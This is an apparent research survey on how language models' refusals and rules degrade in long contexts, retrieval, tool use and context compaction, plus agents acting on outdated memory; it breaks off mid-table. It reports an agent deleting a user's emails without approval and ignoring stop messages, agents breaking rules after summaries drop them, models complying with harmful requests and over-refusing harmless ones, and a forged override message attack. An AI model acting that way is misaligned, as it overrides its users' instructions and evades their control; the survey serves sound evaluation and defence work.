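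OpenAI also added emotional reliance on the model and signs of psychosis, mania or delusion to its standard pre-release tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies on the mental health test rose from 27.3% for the August version of ChatGPT's default model to 92.6% for the October version. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score was bound to be low, and the rise probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use.

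Later tests also varied where the earlier turns of a conversation came from. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI typically used very long conversations whose earlier turns contained bad replies from past models, and the new model had to avoid following their example. A failure on such a test could come from the length or from the bad replies. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added simulated users who respond to whatever the model writes. Unlike a fixed transcript, this tests how the model deals with the consequences of its own earlier replies.

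A long history can also help a model refuse, because earlier messages may reveal what a user intends. A question that looks ordinary by itself can be alarming if the user threatened someone an hour before. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that an update improved safe responses in such long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not give the starting rates. If 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate for suicide and self-harm was at most 67%, because a higher rate would now exceed 100%. That would mean the older system failed in at least a third of these deliberately difficult cases.

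In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did significantly better on conversations in which the user's intent becomes clear only from the whole exchange. Astra also resisted attempts to talk it out of refusing better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. This is encouraging because deliberate attacks are usually harder to withstand than accidental clutter. But comparing two models does not show whether either one refuses as reliably late in a conversation as at the start. Testers would need to make the same requests of the same model at different points. OpenAI ran a similar test in October 2025 with requests for self-harm instructions, and found that the safety of the updated GPT-5 held up better over long conversations.

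### Safe documents can lead to unsafe answers

Retrieved documents differ from padding because they are supposed to be relevant to the question. A company might expect a model that answers from a trusted collection to be safer than one that answers from memory. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that the opposite is often true. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for answering with retrieved documents.)

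One study put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without documents. For each question, a search program found five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the prompt instructed the model to answer from them. A separate model classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with documents. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

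Harmful paragraphs explain little of this rise, because only 5.3% of the document sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The table separates those sets from the safe ones.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
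| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

A perfect filter that replaced every unsafe document set with a safe one would lower Llama-3-8B's rate only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming the model then answered those questions as it answered the rest.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit. In others, the model added harmful details from its training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. It had not given these details when it had no documents.

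Gemma-7B appears to be an exception, but partly because it handles documents badly. It answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2% of them, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. As with GPT-4.1-nano, some of its apparent safety came from its inability to do the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better counterexample because it was the most accurate of the eleven models on the harmless questions and still gave few unsafe answers. This suggests that retrieval can be useful without weakening refusals much.

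### Random, on-topic and exact-answer documents

Some documents are merely on the same subject as a harmful request, while others contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these cases by supplying the documents directly instead of leaving the choice to a search program. They wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in known Wikipedia articles, and used 346 of them to test five small open models under four conditions:

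- no documents
- random documents on harmless subjects, such as gardens
- documents on the subject of the question, without the answer
- documents that include the article with the answer

Comparing random documents with no documents tests the effect of extra text. Comparing on-topic documents with random ones tests the effect of a dangerous subject. The last condition adds the harmful information itself. The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

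| Model | No documents | Random | On-topic | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Some of the questions concern historical events, so a correct answer is not always harmful. The researchers had three safety classifiers judge each answer separately, and counted it as unsafe if at least two judged it unsafe. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the exact answer was available and the fewest with random documents. Compared with no documents, on-topic documents left the rate of unsafe answers about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but raised it slightly for Phi and clearly for Qwen.

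Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given on-topic documents, it responded that they did not contain the information, but then gave instructions anyway. When given random documents, it responded only that they did not contain the information.

Many of the refusals with random documents came from missing information, so these results don't show that extra text leaves refusals intact. When Phi had documents about gardening, it declined to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents because the documents did not cover the subject. Without documents, it had declined because the request was harmful. Only the refusal without documents is evidence of how Phi would respond if a search found the answer. Gemma's correct answers fell from 25.7% to 2.0% with random documents, so it withheld even answers that it could give from memory. The models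 seem to have limited their answers to what the documents covered, which would hide any weakening of their willingness to refuse harmful requests.

The difference in questions may also explain why Llama-3-8B gave many more unsafe answers with safe documents in the experiment by An and colleagues, while the closely related Llama-3.1-8B did not with on-topic documents in RAG-Safety-Bench. The questions in RAG-Safety-Bench are about specific facts, and none are requests to write harmful content. A model can reuse a safe article about climate change denial to write a misleading speech, but not to supply a missing fact about explosives. The two studies also used different classifiers, so this is only one possible reason.

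Retrieved documents can also cause the opposite error, making a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixed harmful passages into the documents that accompanied harmless questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and more often as the number of harmful passages grew. Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%. A clinician who asks how to assess chest pain could get a refusal because one retrieved page describes a forged medical certificate. If a developer tested only harmful questions, this tendency to refuse would look like good safety.

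### Searching and zooming

The models in these document experiments were given the text, whereas an agent decides when to search. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared four small open models and GPT-4o-mini with agents built on the same models. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% when asked directly and 85% when it could search Wikipedia. Instructions to consider ethical and safety concerns restored some of the lost refusals for most models, but the rate for GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia search fell further, to 76%.

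For a small Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop in refusals. Up to four rounds of searching, with ten documents per round, lowered refusals only slightly further. An and colleagues also found that one document could noticeably change a model's behaviour, but in their experiment adding more documents made the behaviour worse.

Newer and larger models have a similar weakness when they use tools to examine images. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested eleven image-reading models on three sets of harmful requests. In one example, a user supplies a picture of a theft and asks how to do the same. The models answered either directly or with access to four tools that could zoom in, label objects, read text and run code on the image.

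The rate at which models failed to refuse was higher with working tools than without tools for every model on every set of requests, by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 13.6% to 18.1%, and for GPT-5.4 from 14.6% to 16.8%. GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest increase, from 38.7% to 51.3%.

Whether these refusal rates hold depends on how large a change is acceptable. With the two-point margin that Gringras used, none of the eleven results holds. GPT-5.4 comes closest, with an increase of 2.3 points, plus or minus 0.9. With a five-point margin, the results for three models (GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5) would hold even after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

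Gringras measured a much smaller drop with a tool-using loop, but mostly on multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the safe option from a list may still comply with a user's harmful request.

A commercial product had a much larger gap. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of requests on its own and 48.2% in its "Agentic Vision" mode, which has built-in image tools. A developer who reported only the first figure would understate the failure rate of the system people use.

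### Why do refusals weaken?

There are at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different way to restore refusals.

| Explanation | Refusals should recover if testers... |
|---|---|
| The request is too far from the answer | Repeat the request at the end |
| The format of the context is unfamiliar from safety training | Present the same information as ordinary text |
| The model concentrates on the task | Drop the instruction to use tools or documents |
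| The documents supply harmful content | Remove that content |

RAG-Safety-Bench gives the clearest evidence that harmful content in retrieved documents weakens refusals, because unsafe answers were most common when the documents contained the exact answer. But harmful content cannot explain why safe Wikipedia paragraphs made Llama-3-8B less safe, or the results with image tools. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, models failed to refuse at almost the same rate (34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool). Calling a tool seems to have mattered more than what the tool returned.

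To test whether the distance between the request and the answer mattered, Takehi and colleagues repeated the user's request and image just before the final answer. Every model refused more often, and the failure rate fell by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative reduction, it amounts to about 2.9 percentage points, or half the increase that tools had caused. The fake zoom tool had also put the original image back into the context, without much effect, so the improvement may have come from repeating the written request.

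In the same study, refusal failures also became more common as the number of tool calls rose. This is weaker evidence that distance matters, because the model chooses how many calls to make. A model that recognises a harmful request will often stop at once, so a long series of calls may be as much a result of failing to recognise the harm as a cause of it.

The experiments on format are the most tightly controlled. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B running as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The agent's context included tool specifications, which describe each available tool in JSON, a structured format meant for software.

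To find the cause, the researchers measured a pattern in the model's internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. They scored each request by how strongly it produced the pattern, then calculated how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Context | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
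|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chatbot with harmless text of equal length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent with tools described in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent with tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent with JSON and meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Adding harmless text of the same length had a fairly small effect, so length alone cannot explain the drop. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text recovered about 78% of the loss for Llama and Mistral and about half for Qwen. Replacing their words with nonsense but keeping the JSON recovered little or nothing. For these small models, the format mattered more than what the tools could do.

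Pan and colleagues turned this into a safeguard called SafeKeep. The model first judges each request with the tools described in plain text, and only approved requests go on to the normal agent. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. A similar safeguard that kept the JSON in the judging step worked less well, so the gain did not come only from judging the request first.

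Task focus is the hardest explanation to isolate. Takehi and colleagues compared how models began their answers to requests they refused both with and without tools. With tools, 52.3% of these refusals opened with a description of the image, compared with fewer than a fifth without tools. This is consistent with tools drawing attention to the task, but all of these answers were refusals, so their opening words do not show what makes a model comply. Yu and colleagues also favour task focus, because one document caused most of the loss in safety and more accurate retrieval made little difference. However, their agents differed from the plain models in instructions as well as documents.

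Format and task focus may also partly overlap. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use repeatedly pairs JSON descriptions with taking action, so the format itself may lead a model to act. A test of task focus would keep the same documents and tool descriptions and change only whether the prompt tells the model to use them. An and colleagues made a small change of this sort by allowing models to use their own knowledge in addition to the documents. It made almost no difference, but both versions of the prompt still told the model to answer.

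## Do rules survive when earlier context is cut or summarised?

In the long-context experiments, the instructions always stayed in the context. But a long agent run eventually outgrows the context window, and the scaffold then has to remove text, which may include a rule.

### How compaction works

The usual way to shorten an agent's context is compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the software has a model summarise the conversation once the context passes a set length, replaces the older messages with the summary, and continues the task.

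The threshold is often a share of the longest context the model accepts. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default of 90%, while AWS's *Compaction* gives 150,000 tokens for Claude on Amazon's cloud service. The model doing the task normally also writes the summary, but Docker's software lets developers use a different, usually cheaper, model. A cruder method, truncation, removes the oldest messages without summarising them.

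Scaffolds differ in what they keep besides the summary, so the fate of a rule depends on where the company put it.

| Where the rule is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Usually stays word for word |
| User's first message | Stays in some scaffolds; in others, only if the summary repeats it |
| Older chat message or tool result | Stays only if the summary repeats it |
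| File that the scaffold reloads after each summary | Returns in full |

When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, summarises earlier context, it keeps rules from the project's main instruction file intact but summarises rules from instruction files in subfolders along with everything else. It also re-reads up to five recently changed files. An agent can reopen other files itself to recover a draft or code that the summary left out, but it can recover the exact wording of a user's chat message only if the scaffold saved a copy.

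A test can be misleading if its software summarises conversations differently from the finished product. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, keeps the system and input messages when it summarises a conversation. A rule in the task instructions would therefore survive every summary in the test, even if the finished product's scaffold would remove it.

### The deleted emails

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox without permission. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email and calendar. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of emails.

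The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Yue calling trust in the small trial a "rookie mistake". If the test inbox never triggered compaction, repeating the trial could not have revealed the problem.

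Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Yue had tried to delete every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, but was unsure whether any remained. Willison (2026) also describes a screenshot that shows the agent continuing after messages such as "Stop don't do anything". The loss of an earlier instruction does not explain why the agent ignored new ones.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summary prompt. The agent reviewed an inbox under the same instruction until the context passed 100,000 tokens. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

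In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarised, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction to get approval (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue", so they are not 100 independent trials, but the gap is large.

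### Is deletion the cause?

An agent might break a rule after compaction for a reason other than the compaction itself, such as the length of the session. Shiyang Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay*. Each run began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a series of harmless tasks and then a request that would break the rule. Software checked the agent's final tool call, for example by reading the recipient's address.

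Chen ran nine tasks three times each with seven models under seven conditions, making 1,323 runs, 189 of them with ordinary compaction. No model broke the rule while the full history was in the context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Without the rule, they took the action it prohibited in 47% of runs. Measured against that baseline, compaction removed almost two-thirds of the rule's effect.

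After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none.

For five of the models, Chen had another model judge whether the rule was still present after compaction. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Two-thirds of these runs included a deliberate attempt to remove the rule, so they are a poor guide to how often rules disappear by accident, but they are still informative about how agents behave once a rule is gone.

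Chen edited a summary to test whether GLM-5.1 broke a rule because the summary omitted it or because the summary was worse in other ways. With the full history of 5,900 tokens, the model never broke the rule. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. The omission therefore caused the violations in this test, and excessive context length did not, since the summary was shorter than the full history. But 5,900 tokens is short, so the result does not show that GLM-5.1 would still follow a visible rule in a context of 200,000 tokens.

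In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another continued the task. The table shows how often agents broke five organisation-specific rules in 15 runs of each pairing.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

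GLM-5.1 had looked safe in the main experiment because its own summaries usually kept the rule. With summaries from either of the other models, it broke the rule in about half of its runs. Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that writes the summary, not on the agent. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries still ranged from 33% to 93% across agents. A good result for a model that summarises its own work may therefore not hold if a customer uses a cheaper model for the summaries.

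### Which rules disappear?

Chen also varied where the rule appeared, using three models and the five organisation-specific rules. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, as one would expect, since the scaffold never summarised that message. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 points when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 points when it came from a tool.

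The effect of compaction also depended on the kind of rule. Violations of the five organisation-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, rose by 50 points, while violations of four general safety norms rose by only 6. Two of those four, against disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off audit logs, showed no increase. Models often refuse such requests without any written rule, so removing the rule changes their behaviour little.

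A test of harmful requests could therefore show almost no effect from compaction even if the same agent loses its employer's rules. A model can't infer from general caution that a particular company requires emails in English. When rules are closer to common sense, a more careful model may depend less on having them in writing. In OpenAI's simulated offices, for instance, GPT-6 Astra caused almost as few unauthorised outcomes without the confirmation policy as with it.

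Summaries of real work have a similar bias. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 sessions in which people used a coding agent. They extracted 269 instructions that still applied when compaction occurred and had a model judge whether the next summary kept them.

| Instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
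| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All instructions, including other types | 19% |

A second judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5%, with the same broad pattern. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries keep what the agent needs to continue the task, and that rules are lost because the agent needs them only to continue correctly. In the upload example, the agent has to know that it should upload the report, but it can do so without the words "only after a scan".

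### Unchanged scores, missing rules

Salle and colleagues also measured how compaction affects long benchmark tasks, using models much closer to the frontier than gpt-oss-120b. The tasks included reproducing research papers, training small language models and rebuilding existing programs from scratch. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted an average of 15 and 28 times per run.

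Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both accept about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model that accepts 400,000 tokens, scored about 0.60 on the research papers at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but 0.38 at 160,000.

In these benchmarks, an agent can recover more easily from losing context because the goal never changes and its work stays on disk. After each summary, it can reread its code to see what it has already done.

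In the program-building tasks, the first user message contained three rules for the agent: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. In this scaffold, the summary replaced that message, and no file on disk repeated the rules. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules (about 31%), even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

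The average number of missing rules had risen to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that disappears rarely returns. But part of the rise comes from the mix of models. Opus 4.6 kept more rules than the GPT models and summarised its context far less often, so the later averages come mostly from the GPT models.

| Model | Average rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all 3 |
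|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

A developer who looked only at GPT-5.4's benchmark score would have concluded that compaction was harmless.

### Do agents break the missing rules?

A missing rule does damage only if the agent then breaks it, and Salle and colleagues found surprisingly weak evidence that missing rules lead to violations. They first checked whether violations came after the rules were lost. On the two main program-building tasks, Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, but in 10 of them it did so before any compaction, so lost rules cannot explain those violations. GPT-5.4 first broke a rule after a summary had omitted it in 9 of its 11 violating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 6 of 10. But these two models' summaries omitted most rules most of the time, so many violations would have followed an omission even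 if the omission had no effect.

The researchers then excluded runs with a violation before the first summary. In the remaining 60 runs, they checked after every summary whether the agent broke each rule before the next summary. Agents broke a rule missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). All 26 violations were of the internet access rule, for which the rates were 1.8% and 0.9%. The rate doubled when the rule was missing, but with so few violations the difference could easily be due to chance.

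The real coding sessions showed a difference in the same direction. Among instructions that became relevant again, agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). This difference could also be chance. The gap was largest for instructions about how to work, where agents broke 4 of the 7 dropped and 3 of the 19 kept, but picking out the largest gap among several small groups can mislead.

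Salle and colleagues also rescored the runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. Raw scores stayed flat as the number of summaries grew, but the adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below the task average with no summaries to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. Runs with more summaries were also longer, which gave agents more time to break a rule regardless of any effect of summarising.

The contrast with Chen's 38% is mostly due to the design of the tests. Every one of Chen's runs ended with a request for the prohibited action. In the real coding sessions, about half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. Overall, the share of instructions that a summary dropped and the agent then broke was about

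0.19 × 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 0.03,

or 3%, and agents would have broken some of those anyway. Chen's figure is closer to what happens when the task itself leads towards the forbidden action. The inbox experiment was such a case, and its rate after losing the instruction was almost the same, at 37%.

### How realistic are the summaries?

Chen set a tight word limit so that the summary could not just copy the history. In a separate test, tightening the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%, and raised violations from 7% to 28%. The 30% in the main experiment is therefore typical of very short summaries. Salle and colleagues used a popular coding scaffold's default prompt, which sets no word limit and specifies a "detailed but concise" summary.

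Chen's histories were also unusually short. AWS does not let its built-in compaction start below 50,000 tokens, more than eight times the length of the history in Chen's restoration test. Some developers compact earlier with their own software. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

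Rules are harder to keep when the history is longer. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into transcripts of agents using tools. At 10,000 tokens, up to about 90% of the instructions survived summarisation. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's summary prompt kept only 36%, although the summaries were about the same length. So a typical deployment allows a longer summary than Chen did but also has far more text to condense.

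The share of rules that survive varies widely between studies.

| Setting | Rules kept |
|---|---|
| Chen: short histories, tight word limit, some attacks | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues: instructions inserted into long histories | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues: instructions already present in coding tasks | At most 28.6% |
| Salle and colleagues: first summary of a program-building run | 69% |
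| Salle and colleagues: real coding sessions | 81% |

Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open-weight models. In two of their three main settings, they joined separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an early instruction as part of a finished task. The real coding sessions are the best guide to ordinary use, though they all come from one scaffold. They suggest that a summary loses about one in five instructions overall, and more than one in three of those that restrict what the agent may do or how it works.

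These losses also occurred when Chen repeated the test with the summariser from LangMem, a widely used memory library for agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%, although GLM-5.1 had no violations in the main experiment. A model's result with one summariser is therefore weak evidence of its result with another.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 as the agent. Salle and colleagues note that newer models may write better summaries, since Opus 4.6 kept many more rules than GPT-5.3-Codex, but their data cannot separate this from differences in training.

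### Putting the rule back

One remedy, which Chen calls "constraint pinning", is to store each rule separately and add it back to the context after every summary. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens per summary. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as a purchase under the spending limit, compared with 90% when they had the rule in its original place.

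Re-inserting the instruction helped less in the inbox experiment. When Wang and colleagues repeated it in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Before compaction, when the agent had the same instruction and the full history, there were no such sessions.

A likely reason is that some summaries changed the task as well as dropping the instruction. In one example, the user asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Adding the instruction back then leaves the agent with two conflicting accounts of what the user wants. The model may also matter, since Chen did not test gpt-oss-120b.

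The scaffold also has to find the rules before it can store them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any standing instruction to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions they inserted. They then asked another model to choose between two responses, only one of which followed the instruction. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, which is close to chance, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list added.

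The small model reads only what users write, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a company document. Chen's method needs a rule that the scaffold can quote, which excludes unstated expectations. Wang and colleagues describe adding instructions to the list but not removing them, so an agent might keep following one that the user has withdrawn. However, letting later messages cancel a stored rule can lead the agent to drop one that still applies. In Chen's tests, a forged operator message cancelling the rule raised violations from 0% to 17%, and a label stating that messages could not override the rule lowered this only to 10%.

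Asking for better summaries is less effective. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every standing instruction, more survived, but fewer than 40% did in long chats. Emphasis from the user helps to a similar degree. Introducing an instruction with "This is an important constraint" raised its survival rate from 9% to 22% with one summariser.

Chen, Pan and colleagues check the summary before the agent relies on it. Their software lets the agent continue with the full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the agent's next few steps and corrects it if those steps used something the summary left out. This raised accuracy on coding and web-browsing tasks by up to 8.8 points. In coding tasks, 88% of the errors that summaries caused appeared within three steps. But a rule about uploading may not affect the agent's actions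 until hours later, so a check of the next three steps would probably not reveal that the summary had left it out.

Software can enforce some rules even if they are lost from the agent's context. A gate like ARGUS on Yue's inbox could have blocked every deletion until she approved it on screen, whether or not the agent still had her instruction. This works only for rules that software can check. An instruction to explain changes in plain language, or to avoid a certain approach to a problem, still has to remain in the model's context after every summary.

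## Do agents act on out-of-date information?

A summary can preserve every rule and still contain a fact that is no longer true. Agents often act on such facts, even when one more search or tool call would reveal the change. The strongest models usually stop doing this when a notice states what changed, but in practice they may not receive one.

| What is out of date | Example | Where the agent could find the current version |
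|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from training | A museum closed after the model's training ended | On the web |
| A fact in memory | An old note names the user's previous employer | In a newer note |
| A tool result | Someone edits a file after the agent reads it | In the file |
| A permission or other condition | A manager withdraws access after the agent checks it | In the service that controls access |

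### Knowledge from training

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with web search on requests for which a natural choice of person had died. For example, a user might want a veteran British computer scientist to write a foreword, and Tony Hoare was an obvious candidate until he died in March 2026. It also asked the models directly whether each person was still alive.

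At high reasoning effort, nearly all the agents answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions correctly. Their accuracy on the indirect requests was typically 27.5 points lower, and the gap grew to 40.5 points at low effort. The agents usually failed because they never ran a search that would have revealed the death. The researchers kept only requests for which the model always named the person when it had no search tool, so agents should fail less often on ordinary requests.

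Agents can also act on out-of-date information when a search tool fails. *AlphaEval* (2026) attributes about 30% of failures in technology research tasks to models that, after a failed search, filled gaps with old training knowledge without warning the user.

Outdated knowledge can also create security risks when agents write software. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on 60 tasks likely to need third-party packages. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both models did so in every run involving GitHub Actions, a service for automating software workflows, which has no standard command for looking up the newest version. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%.

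An outdated package is not necessarily unsafe. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) measured the risk more directly and found known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of the package versions that agents chose and 1.6% of those that humans chose. In most of these cases, a patched version already existed.

### Why a memory search finds the old fact

An agent with long-term memory usually searches its notes by similarity. The software turns the question and each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's.

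Suppose the memory holds "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later note, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If a user asks which team Sagan plays for now, both notes match the name and subject in the question equally well. They differ only in the team's name, which isn't in the question, and the similarity score doesn't depend on which note is newer.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory search on real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, using Wikidata dates to determine which version was current. On 468 test questions, the top result was the outdated version 53.0% of the time, the current version 46.4% and a different fact 0.6%. The memory held about two versions of each fact, so the search did no better than picking one at random.

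Murshed counts a result as "stale" if it concerns the right fact but gives an old value, and as a "miss" if it concerns the wrong fact. A single accuracy score would combine the two, even though they need different fixes. A search that matches subjects more accurately would reduce misses but could not separate old values from new ones.

One remedy is to rank the newer of the two closest notes first. This raised the share of correct top results to 92.5%, but the model still received the old note. When the notes had no visible dates, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61.1% to 67.7%. With the same notes in reverse order, Qwen gained 13.9 points instead of losing 22.9. A developer who tested only the search would have missed Qwen's drop in accuracy.

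### An old note against current evidence

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, studied what a model does once it has an outdated note. They used tasks such as booking a meeting room under four conditions:

- no memory
- a note with the correct room
- a note with an outdated room
- notes with both rooms

The main measure, "reliance", is the share of tasks in which the model acts on the outdated value. In one set of 150 tasks, the model had only its memory to use. In another 150, called the "Safety suite", the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar. The name is misleading because these tasks also concern everyday matters such as rooms and travel, with no dangerous outcomes.

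The table shows reliance for four sizes of Qwen3, in billions of parameters. For the last column, the researchers made the outdated note look as convincing as they could, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry.

| Size | Outdated note only | Both notes | Outdated note and current calendar | Convincing outdated note and current calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 92% | 50% | 19% | 63% |
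| 1.7B | 99% | 50% | 0% | 72% |
| 4B | 100% | 1% | 0% | 93% |
| 8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The high rates with only an outdated note are unsurprising, since the model had no sign that the note was wrong. When a current calendar was also available, larger models ignored an ordinary outdated note but were the most likely to follow a convincing one. They were better at reading dates, so a false date misled them more. A note could get a false date by accident if a memory system dated it by when the file was last saved. All four models are small, so the pattern may not hold for leading models.

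### Changes that nobody states

In those tasks, the old and new values were both written down. But users often mention something that makes an old fact obsolete without saying that the fact has changed. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, then asks for help planning the week's commute.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from StaleBench, contains 400 such cases hidden in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Some changes replaced the old fact, such as a lease in a new city, while others undermined it indirectly, like the broken leg. The best of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Gemini's results depended heavily on how the question was asked.

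| Type of question | Example | Fact replaced | Fact undermined indirectly |
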